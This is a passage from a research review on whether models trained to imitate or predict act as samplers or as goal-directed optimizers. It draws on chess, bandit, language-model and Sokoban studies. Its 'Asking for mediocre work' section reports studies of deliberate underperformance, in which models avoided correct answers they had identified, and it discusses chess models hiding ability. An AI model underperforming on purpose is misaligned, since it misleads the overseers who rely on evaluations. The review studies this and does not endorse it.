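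A random opening is also not quite a setback. Both sides' opening moves are random, so the model isn't necessarily behind, and it has no mistake of its own to recover from. The experiment shows that signs of weak play in the game record can make a model play weakly, and self-delusion depends on this effect.

Later work with another chess model supports the idea that weak play can hide ability. Maia-2 predicts human moves from the position and the players' ratings, but does not see earlier moves. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected over a million positions where Maia-2 chose a blunder at the lowest rating and the best move at higher ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96 percent accurate at every rating, so the model still represented the relevant facts when imitating a beginner. Retraining only the last layer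 raised how often it chose the best move from 14.4 to 82.8 percent for ratings below 1200. The retraining used the best moves as labels, but most of the gain remained when Jiao and colleagues trained the layer only on the network's activity at the highest rating and then used it at lower ones.

Researchers agree less about how much the path to a position matters. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained a similar chess transformer and found that its internal activity did not depend on the moves that led to a position. If that were also true of Karvonen's models, the move history could not be what made them play worse. But the position alone can also reveal weak players, because 20 random moves leave pieces where no competent player would put them.

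Kumar S found that adding the last 20 moves as input raised the share of human moves predicted correctly by 5.24 percentage points over a model that saw only the position. *Chessformer* (2026) suggests that move history helps because it provides information about the player, especially at low ratings. Kumar S also argues that players think differently just after a blunder. A sampler could therefore play worse after a mistake both because weak players make more mistakes and because a mistake can unsettle a good player.

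Ordinary changes to the opening seem to matter little. In *Game Arena* (2026), the chess ranking of general-purpose language models stayed much the same when games began from 20 popular openings. These openings contain only one move by each side and don't suggest weak players. A more direct test would compare two games that reach the same balanced position, one through sensible moves and the other through a pair of mistakes that cancel out. An optimizer should choose equally good moves in both, unless it is using the history to judge its opponent.

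### Errors in a language model's own record

Something like self-delusion also appears in general-purpose language models. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total while looking up one new number per turn. They replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less often the models correctly updated their previous total at turn 100. This measure did not count errors carried over from earlier turns. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect with an error-free history, but they also got worse when the history contained errors.

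Versions of the Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have oriented these models toward succeeding at the task instead of continuing the text, which would be important for the question of inner optimizers. They also offer a simpler explanation, that the models' earlier reasoning is removed from the record and they work out each new answer without referring to the old ones. Removing the earlier turns also reduced the effect of past errors in models that answer directly, so a change of objective isn't needed to explain the improvement.

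Reasoning at length doesn't always protect a model from errors in its prompt. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (*Contextual Drag*, 2026) gave 11 reasoning models incorrect solutions to problems the models were about to solve, and performance typically dropped by 10 to 20 percent. On ten hard competition problems, one incorrect solution lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 51.9 to 17.5 percent, but GPT-5's only from 88.8 to 88.1 percent. Many models still did worse even when the prompt said the solution was wrong.

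These drops are weaker evidence of self-delusion. The incorrect solutions came from a fixed set of three models per task, so they often weren't the tested model's own. In an arithmetic puzzle, the new solutions also resembled the wrong ones in structure. A model that inferred that the solver was weak should make more mistakes of every kind, whereas one that copied from an incorrect solution should repeat its particular mistakes. Experimenters can separate these explanations by placing the errors in one problem and testing the model on an unrelated one.

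### Comparing a recovery with those in the data

As with physical disturbances, a model can learn to recover from setbacks by copying if its training data contain enough comebacks. A test should therefore compare the model with recorded players who suffered the same loss and still achieved the requested return. In the three-action example, 30 percent of all players chose the safe action after losing their points, but none of those who still reached 3 did. Comparing the sampler with all players would make its avoidance of the safe action look like planning.

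Training methods can add recoveries that the original data lacked. Ortega and colleagues describe one in which the model acts and an expert then supplies the action they would have taken in the same situation, so the model can learn to imitate good responses to its own mistakes. Retraining a model on its own games has a similar effect. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, a transformer asked to win at tic-tac-toe against a random opponent scored 0.71 when it moved first, counting a draw as half a win. After two rounds of retraining on its own games, it scored 0.83. Since enough rounds of this can make a policy nearly optimal, a model could respond very well to setbacks just by reproducing what its successful predecessors did.

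In chess, as in 2048, too many positions occur only once for the experimenter to count matching recoveries. Otter already predicts the next move and the result of each game. If its developers also gave it the result as an input, it could predict the moves of players who came back to win, and those predictions could substitute for the counts. They would be a rough substitute, since Otter's first choice matches the human move only 55 percent of the time.

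In a small task, the experimenter can control which comebacks appear in the training data. In the three-action example, the experimenter would remove every training episode in which a player lost points and then chose gamble A, but keep the episodes in which players who had never earned anything chose among all three actions in the usual proportions. A network that treated the two situations as alike could still choose A after a loss, but only about a third of the time. If it chose A nearly every time at a temperature of 1, neither the recorded comebacks nor this kind of generalization would explain it.

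## Running the tests on language models

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. Most language models have no input for a target return, so developers and users ask for success in other ways. The sampler's formula applies to all of these ways, but its predictions depend on what counted as success in the training data.

### Three ways to condition on success

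Quality tokens are the closest equivalent to a target return. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), a program scores each sentence or line of the training documents. It inserts a "good" token before those that reach a threshold and a "bad" token before the rest. The user requests good text by starting the output with the good token.

With only two labels, a sampler given the good token writes good continuations in proportion to how often they appear in the data, whatever their exact scores. Suppose that after a certain opening, 60 percent of the recorded continuations score 2 out of 10, 30 percent score 6 and 10 percent score 9. If the threshold for the good label is 5, the sampler writes a continuation that scores 6 three quarters of the time and one that scores 9 otherwise. A return maximizer would always write one that scores 9, while a target hitter could write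 either, since both earn the good label.

Without a label, a language model has to infer what kind of document it is continuing. *Steerable by Design* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on Wikipedia and Reddit. The model averages its predictions for the two sites, weighted by how probable each site is given the text so far, so a few Reddit-like sentences can make it imitate Reddit. If the model receives the source as a separate input, it no longer needs to weight the two sites. Similarly, in a setback test, an early blunder should no longer make a sampler play worse if the input identifies the player as careful. But if the input only states that the player won, the sampler still has to infer the player's skill from the moves.

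Users can also write a prompt that describes an expert or a good result. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al.) points out that this conditions the model on the text of the prompt, not on the truth of what it describes. A sampler given the opening "A leading expert explains" continues it the way documents with that opening continue. If experts wrote 30 percent of those documents and were right 90 percent of the time, while the other writers were right 40 percent of the time, the sampler is right 55 percent of the time. An optimizer that treated the prompt as a request for a correct answer would give the most accurate answer it could.

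The last method is the rejection-sampling fine-tuning described earlier, which trains on outputs that succeeded. The behavior policy is the original model. Suppose it tries method A in 80 percent of its attempts at a problem and method B in the rest, and a checker accepts 25 percent of the A attempts and 75 percent of the B attempts. The sampler still uses A 57 percent of the time, and its success rate rises only from 35 to 46 percent.

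### What changes in the tests

For quality tokens and prompts, the experimenter usually can't compute an exact sampler, because developers rarely publish their full training data and most long passages occur only once. The usual workaround is to train small models, like the chess and padlock transformers in the previous section, on known data. An experimenter can write a program that generates documents with known probabilities, label the documents by quality, and change how often each continuation occurs. Results from these small models may not carry over to large ones.

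Filtered fine-tuning is easier to test because anyone with the original model and the checker can draw thousands of outputs for one prompt, discard the failures and tally the rest. These tallies estimate the exact sampler's distribution for that prompt, which can then be compared with the fine-tuned model's outputs.

The luck test needs a source of randomness outside the model. When a model adds a token, the next state is the old text plus that token, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of token. If a fixed program grades the text, the task is deterministic, and a sampler with good coverage can do as well as a planner. Games with dice, unpredictable opponents and tools that sometimes fail add luck. An unreliable checker does too, because it can label a bad output as a success.

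Measuring action probabilities is also harder if the model reasons in writing before it acts. By the end of the reasoning, the model usually gives one answer a probability close to 1, so the experimenter has to repeat the whole process many times and count the final choices. Running the same model with reasoning turned off is also useful, because a model that lists and compares options in writing is searching in the text, and may or may not do anything similar within a single prediction.

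### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

Most language models go through further training after they have learned to predict text, and much of it is reinforcement learning. A common version uses the penalty described earlier for straying from the original model. It subtracts from the average reward a number β times the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between an output's new probability and its old one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* shows that the ideal policy for this objective is:

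**P(output, new) = P(output, original) × e^(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z**

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the Bayes' rule update mentioned earlier, with the reward as the evidence.

The proof solves this formula for the reward and substitutes the result into the objective. The original probabilities cancel, which leaves a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the trained policy and the one in the formula. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so no other policy does better. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole trajectory. If the environment is partly random, however, the formula would also make lucky events more probable, which no policy can do.

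Suppose the original model gives answer A 80 percent of the time and answer B 20 percent, and the rewards are 0 for A and 1 for B.

| β | How often the ideal policy gives B |
|---|---|
| Very large | 20% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% |
| 0 (no penalty) | 100% |

The first row is the original model and the last is a return maximizer. Every row in between is also an exact sampler for some choice of labels. For β = 0.5, developers could label every B answer and 13.5 percent of the A answers as good, and a sampler asked for good answers would then give B 65 percent of the time. Matching and optimizing are therefore two ends of one scale of behavior, and we can't tell where a model lies on that scale just from knowing that developers used reinforcement learning.

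Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue in their 2022 paper that the penalty explains why this kind of training works. Without it, the ideal policy puts all its probability on the single best output, even if the reward is a perfect measure of what people want. They also note that a method that minimizes a different divergence, and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets comparable results. Hubinger and colleagues likewise count fine-tuning with a KL penalty as a form of conditioning, though they are unsure whether models trained on human feedback are best described as predictors.

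The result is theoretical and concerns the ideal policy, which real training may never reach. Like Russo's theorem, it doesn't show how a network computes its choices. But it suggests a better measurement. A single value of β should account for how training changed the odds in many pairs of answers with known rewards. An experimenter who has the model from before and after training can check this and report how far training moved it.

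### Base models and post-trained models

Several groups have compared models before and after this further training by asking them to choose at random with stated probabilities. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent. It chose A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. But when asked to describe the distribution in a single answer, it correctly gave 70 and 30 percent.

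The mismatch is the share of probability in the wrong place, from 0 for a perfect match to 1. On five such tasks, the original versions of three models had an average mismatch of about 0.2, and the versions trained to follow instructions had 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54. In the OLMo-2 models, whose developers released every stage of training, the mismatch rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, 0.411 after training on preferences, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. More training on ordinary text and code did not increase the mismatch.

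Preference training produced the largest increase in determinism, but the supervised stage produced nearly as large an increase without using any reward. Greater determinism is therefore weak evidence that a model has become an optimizer. A network trained on one good answer per question might become more certain just by copying those answers.

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, found the same behavior in eight models. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" with 45 percent probability, it did so in 2 of 100 calls. Its answers switched almost completely to "1" when the requested probability crossed 50 percent, even at the highest temperature the service allowed. In a genetics task, five models correctly calculated that they should assign a fragment to gene A 40 percent of the time, but they almost never assigned it to gene A.

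Written reasoning seems to make this worse. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six models with nine stated probabilities, from 1 to 99 percent. The open model Qwen3.8 missed the stated probability by an average of 9.1 percentage points when it answered immediately and 18.4 when it reasoned first. With a tool that returned random numbers, the average error of all six models fell from between 15 and 19 points to between 1 and 3, so the models could evidently follow the instruction if something else supplied the randomness.

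When the models could see their previous choices, some filled quotas. When asked to choose an option a third of the time, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences of ten choices. Independent random choices would produce exactly three in only about 12 of the 48. Someone who saw only the average would think the model was sampling correctly.

Averaging can also hide a preference for whichever option is listed first. In one version of a game that Foster used, the payoffs gave the models no reason to prefer either option, but in one of the roles Gemma 4 picked the first one listed in all 1,440 replies. Foster had put each option first equally often, so the pooled result was exactly 50 percent. Frequency tests on language models should therefore report results separately for each wording and order.

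These tasks test whether a model can randomize when asked, which doesn't show whether it matches its training data. A sampler might give the same answer every time because the people in its data did. The results still matter for every test that counts choices, because post-training can make a language model's choices look like greedy decoding even at a temperature of 1.

### Repeated choices with rewards

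In repeated choices, people often match probabilities, choosing each option roughly in proportion to how often it pays off. If one slot machine pays 75 percent of the time and another 25 percent, they choose the better one about 75 percent of the time. A sampler asked for a win does the same if its data contain both machines equally often, whereas a maximizer always chooses the better one.

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) gave three models this choice as a game about visiting two planets, X and Y. Each model played 200 runs of 100 rounds and saw its earlier choices and their results. At a temperature of zero, DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 chose the better planet 95, 96 and 98 percent of the time, respectively.

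Other parts of the experiment suggest a simpler explanation than maximizing, which is that the models tend to start with planet X and rarely switch. They almost always chose X first, and X was the better planet, so this habit would produce most of the high score. When both planets paid 25 percent of the time, the models still stuck to one of them for at least 80 of the 100 rounds in 90 to 97 percent of runs. To rule out this explanation, an experimenter would have to make Y the better planet in half the runs.

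The decoding settings also matter, and two of the four were in effect greedy. One used a temperature of zero. The other sampled only from the most probable tokens that together reached 50 percent, which leaves only the more probable option when there are two. The stubborn play persisted in most of the remaining runs, so greedy decoding doesn't fully explain it.

Other studies don't find one consistent rule. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), 78 to 91 percent of the models' choices matched those of a player guided by recent results, and the models mostly learned slowly over 100 rounds. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that in a gambling task, DeepSeek and one OpenAI model chose very consistently, while the other models varied their choices more, as people did. Behavior also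 depends on the task. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) found large differences between models in predicting coin flips, but all behaved randomly when estimating how long people live.

### Asking for mediocre work

A user can run a target sweep on a language model by asking it to do worse than it can. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, told models to answer multiple-choice questions at a given fraction of their normal accuracy. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25 percent. These are the scores in percent:

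| Requested fraction | Qwen3.5-4B | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 90.2 | 96.8 | 97.6 |
| 80% | About 90 | 98.0 | 96.8 |
| 60% | About 90 | 98.0 | 91.6 |
| 40% | 89.6 | 22.4 | 12.8 |
| 20% (Gemini: 30%) | Not tested | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Qwen's curve is flat. Claude's and Gemini's are flat at first and then drop far below the diagonal. A score of 1.2 percent is much worse than guessing, so Claude and Gemini must have identified most of the right answers to avoid them. They were therefore not maximizing correct answers, at least when asked for low scores.

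The drop may occur because models have difficulty making random choices. A model that answers each question separately has to randomize to get 40 percent right. If it always takes the more probable option, it will answer correctly whenever the requested accuracy is above 50 percent and incorrectly whenever it is below. This is roughly what Claude and Gemini did. If this explanation is right, the high scores at 60 and 80 percent are not evidence of a preference for doing well. A better test would put ten questions in one prompt and ask for exactly four correct answers, which a model can achieve by counting.

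Gan and colleagues could produce intermediate scores another way, by training a small add-on to Qwen on a weaker model's answers and adjusting the add-on's strength from outside the model. For targets of 72, 54 and 36 percent, the model scored 72.2, 55.9 and 35.6. A plot of score against target can therefore be a nearly perfect diagonal even if the model never receives a target.

Asking a model to imitate a weak student usually has little effect. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues gave this instruction to more than 20 models on medical, reading and mathematics exams, and accuracy typically changed by less than 1 percentage point. GPT-5's SAT mathematics score fell from 92.4 to 91.4 percent. The researchers suggest that the models' tendency to answer correctly overrides the instruction. However, Llama2-7B, which got only 23 percent of the same questions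 right, barely changed either. In the robot tasks, the height of a flat line helped to distinguish a maximizer from a model that ignored its target. It can't do so here, because the models already try to answer correctly without being told to imitate a student.

More specific instructions may work better. *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* (Apartsin, Sason and Aperstein, 2026) gave models a list of the mathematical skills a simulated student had and lacked. The models could partly suppress the missing skills while keeping the rest, though some models did this much better than others. An experimenter should try several ways of describing the lower level before concluding from a flat curve that a model is maximizing.

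### Studies of goal-directedness

A model may fail a planning test because it can't do the task or because it isn't trying to. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) separates these by comparing a model's performance with what its own abilities would allow. The score is the model's improvement over random choices, divided by the improvement it would make if it used its abilities fully. For example, if random choices build a 14-centimeter tower on average, the model could build an 18-centimeter tower by using its abilities fully, and it actually builds a 17-centimeter one, the score is 0.75.

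The tasks involved stacking up to five blocks in a simulated world. The researchers estimated each model's abilities from separate subtasks, such as measuring a block with an unreliable ruler. Most of the eight models, all from early 2025 or before, scored below 1. This was partly because they took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task.

Some tasks included disturbances. In one, the program replaced 20 percent of the actions with random ones, and in another it knocked down a half-built tower and let the model rebuild or give up. Rebuilding shows persistence, but a sampler trained on stories of persistent people would rebuild too. The score is most useful as a control, because it shows how well a planner with the same skills should have done.

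Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a model's behavior and also examined the network's internals. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that reasons before it acts, navigate grids written as text. In the smallest grids, 97 percent of its moves were on a shortest path to the goal, compared with 79 percent in the largest. Mirroring or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is evidence that the model had not memorized the layouts, though a model following a simple rule for moving toward the goal would also pass.

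The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17 percent of episodes, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were toward the key. They suggest that the model associates keys with progress because of games in its training data. Distribution matching would produce such a habit, while a planner optimizing only for reaching the goal would not detour for the key. But the model still chose the best move 97 percent of the time in these grids, so the habit affected its navigation only modestly.

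To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The probes identified about 70 percent of the squares correctly and usually placed the goal within two steps of its true position. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right in the reconstructed one, so many apparent planning failures may have happened because the model misperceived the grid.

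Other probes were used to predict the model's next ten moves at once. After the model had reasoned, they predicted its next move correctly 66 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Before it had reasoned, they got the next five moves all correct 7.3 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for guessing. So the network contains some information about moves several steps ahead. A sampler could contain it too, since an agent with fixed habits also has predictable next moves. Evidence of an inner optimizer would have to show that the network represents alternative routes and chooses between them by how well they serve the goal. Arghal and colleagues altered the network's activity to move the agent or the goal in its internal map. The model's choices changed only when they altered every layer at once, which gives little indication of how the network uses the map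 to choose.

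## Scoring the results and ruling out lookalikes

The experimenter has to decide which explanation a test's pattern of choices supports. Psychologists face the same problem when they fit rival models to people's choices, and they usually score each model by its likelihood, the probability it gave to the choices that occurred. Probabilities of independent choices multiply, so a model that gave three choices probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a likelihood of 0.36. Likelihoods from different tests multiply in the same way, provided each model keeps the same settings throughout. For example, the experimenter can't give a maximizer one error rate in the luck test and another in the setback test to improve the fit.

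A strict return maximizer gives every inferior action a probability of zero, so a single slip by a network would refute the hypothesis that it maximizes return. The experimenter therefore has to allow for slips, and should estimate their rate from control networks trained by Q-learning, not from the network under test.

### Fifteen runs out of twenty

In the earlier slot-machine task where the better arm makes up 5 percent of the recorded pulls, the sampler pulls that arm 32 percent of the time. Suppose the control maximizers, which occasionally slip, pull it 95 percent of the time. The experimenter trains 20 return-conditioned networks and draws one choice from each at a temperature of 1, and 15 of them choose the better arm.

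Each of those 15 choices is about three times as probable under the maximizer (0.95 ÷ 0.32). Each of the other five is about 14 times as probable under the sampler (0.68 ÷ 0.05). Multiplying the ratios for all 20 choices gives a likelihood ratio of about 25 to 1 in favor of the maximizer.

Neither account fits the result, despite the large ratio. A maximizer with a 95 percent success rate would do this badly only about 0.3 percent of the time, and the sampler would do this well about once in 10,000 experiments. The ratio shows only which account fits less badly. It is also fragile, because if one more network had chosen the worse arm, it would have favored the sampler by about 1.6 to 1.

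*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* recommends simulating choices from each rival model and counting how often the scoring identifies the model that produced them. Here the scoring would be wrong in fewer than one in a thousand simulated experiments. But the simulations assume that one of the two models is correct, so they can't reveal when both are wrong. The guide describes this as a major but often overlooked problem with model comparison, which ranks only the models included.

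A policy that pulls the better arm 75 percent of the time would fit, and at least two kinds of policy could do that. One is a maximizer that pulls the worse arm by mistake a quarter of the time. Another is the penalized optimizer described earlier, whose odds of pulling the better arm equal the players' odds times a constant. The players' odds are 1 to 19, so reaching 3 to 1 takes a constant of 57, compared with the sampler's 9. Changing the temperature can't make the sampler fit, because it can't raise an arm's probability from below 50 percent to above it.

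The candidates separate when the better arm's share of the data changes. These are the probabilities of pulling it:

| Policy | 1% share | 5% share | 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler | 8% | 32% | 90% |
| Greedy sampler | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Model that ignores its target | 1% | 5% | 50% |
| Maximizer with 25% slips | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Penalized optimizer | 37% | 75% | 98% |

Suppose the experimenter trains 20 more networks on data with equal shares, and 19 choose the better arm. This result favors the penalized optimizer over the careless maximizer by about 12 to 1, and this time the penalized optimizer also fits the result. Under the penalized optimizer, 19 or fewer networks would choose the better arm about 29 percent of the time. Under the careless maximizer, 19 or more would do so only about 2 percent of the time. The second experiment is a fair test because the first had already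 fixed both policies' settings.

A single choice from each network also can't show whether all 20 networks give the better arm a probability of 75 percent, or 15 always choose it and five never do. Reading the probabilities from the networks would distinguish the two cases. In the second case, no single policy describes what the training produces, and the experimenter should look for differences between the networks, as with the small transformers that learned different rules for parentheses.

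### Checking absolute fit

*Cognitive Models in Intelligence Research* warns that statistical tests of fit often miss real discrepancies when there are few trials and detect irrelevant ones when there are many. With 20 choices, a network whose true rate was 45 percent would usually pass as a sampler with a rate of 32 percent. A network with a rate of 34 percent would fail the same test with 10,000 choices, even though it approximates the sampler very closely. Experimenters who test absolute fit should therefore report the size of the discrepancy along with the test result.

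In tasks with many steps, researchers should also let each rival model play whole episodes by itself. Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2016), in *Computational cognitive neuroscience*, reviewed more than 300 studies and argued that researchers had largely overlooked this kind of simulation. *Ten simple rules* describes their example of a simulated learner choosing between options whose payoffs later reverse. A model that just repeats earlier choices predicts the learner's next choice better than one that switches after losses. But the repeating model ignores rewards, so when it plays alone, it never adapts to the reversal.

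The same could happen in a grid world, where agents often keep walking in the same direction. A rule that repeats the last move would predict many of their steps but almost never reach the goal.

### Agents, devices and goal-directedness

Two formal methods compare goals with other explanations of behavior. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) calculate the probability that a moving object is an "agent", which optimizes a goal, rather than a "device", which maps inputs directly to outputs. In their grid world, a device chooses each move based only on its previous move and what is in front of it. An agent heads for one of four balloons by a shortest route but sometimes makes errors. The method averages the likelihood of the object's path over all the devices, does the same for the agents, and applies Bayes' rule with equal starting odds.

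The test classified an object that ran in circles as a device, and one that went straight to a balloon as an agent, with odds of about 940 to 1. Another object took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, but it was still classified as an agent because the device explanations fit its path even less well.

Like the slot-machine comparison, this method measures relative fit. When an object moved at random for 100 steps, the method gave a 92 percent probability that it was a device. Yet assigning each of the four directions a probability of 25 percent would have predicted its moves about 20 times better than the device account did. The result also depends on which agents the method considers. An object that set off toward one balloon and then turned to another looked like a device until Orseau and colleagues included agents that can switch goals.

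An "agent" in this sense does not have to search. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well even without the program's tree search. The network only reacts to the current position, but it is easier to describe it as wanting to win than as a long list of weights. A sampler trained on strong players could look like an agent for the same reason. To use the method on return-conditioned models, an experimenter would have to add the exact sampler to the list of devices.

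MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead measure how much better a goal predicts behavior than random guessing does. The experimenter picks a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. This function defines a family of policies, one for each value of β, that take each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). At β = 0, the choices are random, and as β increases, the policy approaches a perfect maximizer. The score is the average log-probability that the best-fitting policy in this family gives to the observed actions, minus the average log-probability under random guessing.

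In their example, a mouse that can go left or right moves toward cheese 80 percent of the time. The best-fitting policy does the same and has an average log-probability of −0.50. Guessing has an average of −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

With only two arms, some value of β matches any choice probability exactly, so the score measures only how lopsided the choices are. A model that pulls the better arm 75 percent of the time scores 0.13. An exact sampler trained on equal shares of both arms pulls the better one 90 percent of the time and scores 0.37, although it only copies its training data. When the better arm's share of the training data is 5 percent, the sampler scores 0.07 with a negative β, which means the fitted policy favors the worse arm. MacDermott and colleagues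 note that a policy that minimizes a utility function can score as high as one that maximizes it, and they suggest giving the minimizer's score a negative sign.

The measure alone therefore can't distinguish a sampler from an optimizer, but it can help identify a goal once other tests have ruled out copying. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if an agent receives an instruction, the candidate goal has to include it. Over a full sweep of targets, a target hitter would score low for maximizing return and high for matching the requested return.

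The choice of candidate goals also matters because some fit trivially. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that even sensible goals have no natural level of detail. A tennis player who wins may have wanted to win, or to win by a certain margin. They conclude that these scores measure how well a formal model fits a system and can't be objective measures of goal-directedness. This matters less in a small task, where the experimenter names the rival goals beforehand, but the result still holds only relative to those goals.

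### Policies that can pass for planners

The greedy sampler is the easiest lookalike to rule out. The experimenter can make the better arm rare in the data or read the network's probabilities before greedy decoding.

A model that ignores its target can look like a maximizer because both produce a flat line in a sweep. Comparing the model's score with that of behavior cloning separates the two, unless the recorded players were so good that cloning also scores near the maximum. In that case, the experimenter has to add bad episodes and train again, as in the coin task. Checking whether the target affects the action probabilities doesn't separate them, because a maximizer also ignores the target.

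A poorly trained sampler is harder to recognize because its errors can favor any action, including the better one. More data and longer training should bring it closer to the count-based sampler. Its higher prediction error also reveals it. In the 5 percent task, the exact sampler has an average loss (the negative log-probability of the recorded action) of 0.63 on the winning pulls. The loss would be 1.03 for a network that gave the better arm 75 percent and 2.05 for a maximizer that gave it 95 percent.

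So in a state with plenty of data, training on prediction pushes the network away from maximizing. If 20 networks trained this way really did favor the better arm, the most likely explanation would be a mistake in the training or the labels. A network could more easily behave like an optimizer in states that the data don't cover, because doing so there wouldn't increase its training loss. The sampler's formula gives no prediction for those states, so the experimenter needs other models for comparison, such as a network that copies from the most similar recorded states.

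A sampler may also look like a target hitter because it copies people or programs that were optimizing. If the players in the earlier three-action task were target hitters, they would all have chosen gamble A after losing their points, and a sampler would do so too. Training a new model on players who chose in fixed proportions would show whether this had happened. When the experimenter can't replace the players, unusual requests may help. For example, if the players were experts who always tried to win, their losses were usually accidental, so a sampler asked for a loss should play well and then blunder, while a target hitter should lose by the surest route.

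This method cannot show whether a network plans to reach a goal of its own or only to predict the experts when the same action is best for both the experts' goal and the requested one. A network might predict expert planners in new positions by working out what they would plan, so its choices would not distinguish the two cases.

No behavioral test can fully rule out the last lookalike, a large set of learned rules. Two language models, for example, can succeed at the same task in different ways. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) examined a rhyming task for which earlier work had found that Claude plans ahead. The small model Gemma-2-2B solved it by improvising, with no sign of an intermediate plan inside the network.

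The boundary between rules and planning may also be unclear. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found planning mechanisms in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, but the models didn't use the same circuit for every task. They seem to learn planning piecemeal, starting with common tasks. A model like this could pass some planning tests and fail others that look equally hard.

### Why behavior can't settle the matter

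Any finite set of test results is consistent with both search and a large enough lookup table. To build the table, someone could run a search program on every test situation and store the action it chooses, or its action probabilities if it chooses at random. The table would reproduce every result without searching. *Ten simple rules* makes a similar point about a model with one parameter for each observed choice, which fits the choices perfectly without explaining them.

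Testing a model on new situations makes a lookup table an implausible explanation for its success. A maze in which 40 squares can each be open or blocked has about a trillion possible layouts, and a network with a million parameters can't store a separate answer for each. If the network does well on layouts drawn at random after training, it must be computing something more general. It could be running a search or applying a set of rules that each cover billions of layouts.

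Choosing between these explanations requires assumptions about what the network is likely to have learned. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) discusses an impossibility result, under which an observer can learn nothing useful about how an agent plans from its behavior without assuming something about its planning or its goals. One such assumption is that shorter explanations are preferable. This might favor search over a huge table, but the shortest description of a network's behavior need not match what happens inside it.

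Even if we know that an agent optimizes, we may not know what it believes about the causes of outcomes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to maximize good outcomes and knows exactly how well each one works in training. Treatment 0 succeeds for 40 percent of patients and treatment 1 for 60 percent. Two different beliefs about the underlying causes match everything observed in training, and the AI could hold either one.

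Now the patients also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Under one belief, treatment 0 would succeed 20 percent of the time and treatment 1 would succeed 80 percent of the time. Under the other, the figures are 80 and 40 percent. The AI's choice will depend on which belief it holds, and its past choices don't show which one it holds. Bellot and colleagues also derive conditions under which past behavior does rule out some future choices, but those conditions don't hold in this example.

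### Plans found inside a Sokoban player

Evidence of search has to come from inside the network. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network in the study had learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in planner or a model of the game's rules. Networks of this kind were already known to do better when given extra time to compute before moving. The researchers considered this only partial evidence of planning, because complicated learned heuristics might produce the same behavior.

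They required a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and use them to guide its actions. First they trained simple probes to read two facts about each square from the network's internal activity: the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. These probes did far better than probes that saw only the board, and their combined readings across the grid formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

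The researchers then watched these routes develop. The network seemed to extend them forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In some examples, it replaced a short, unworkable route with a longer one. When the researchers made the player wait five steps, the routes matched its later moves more closely.

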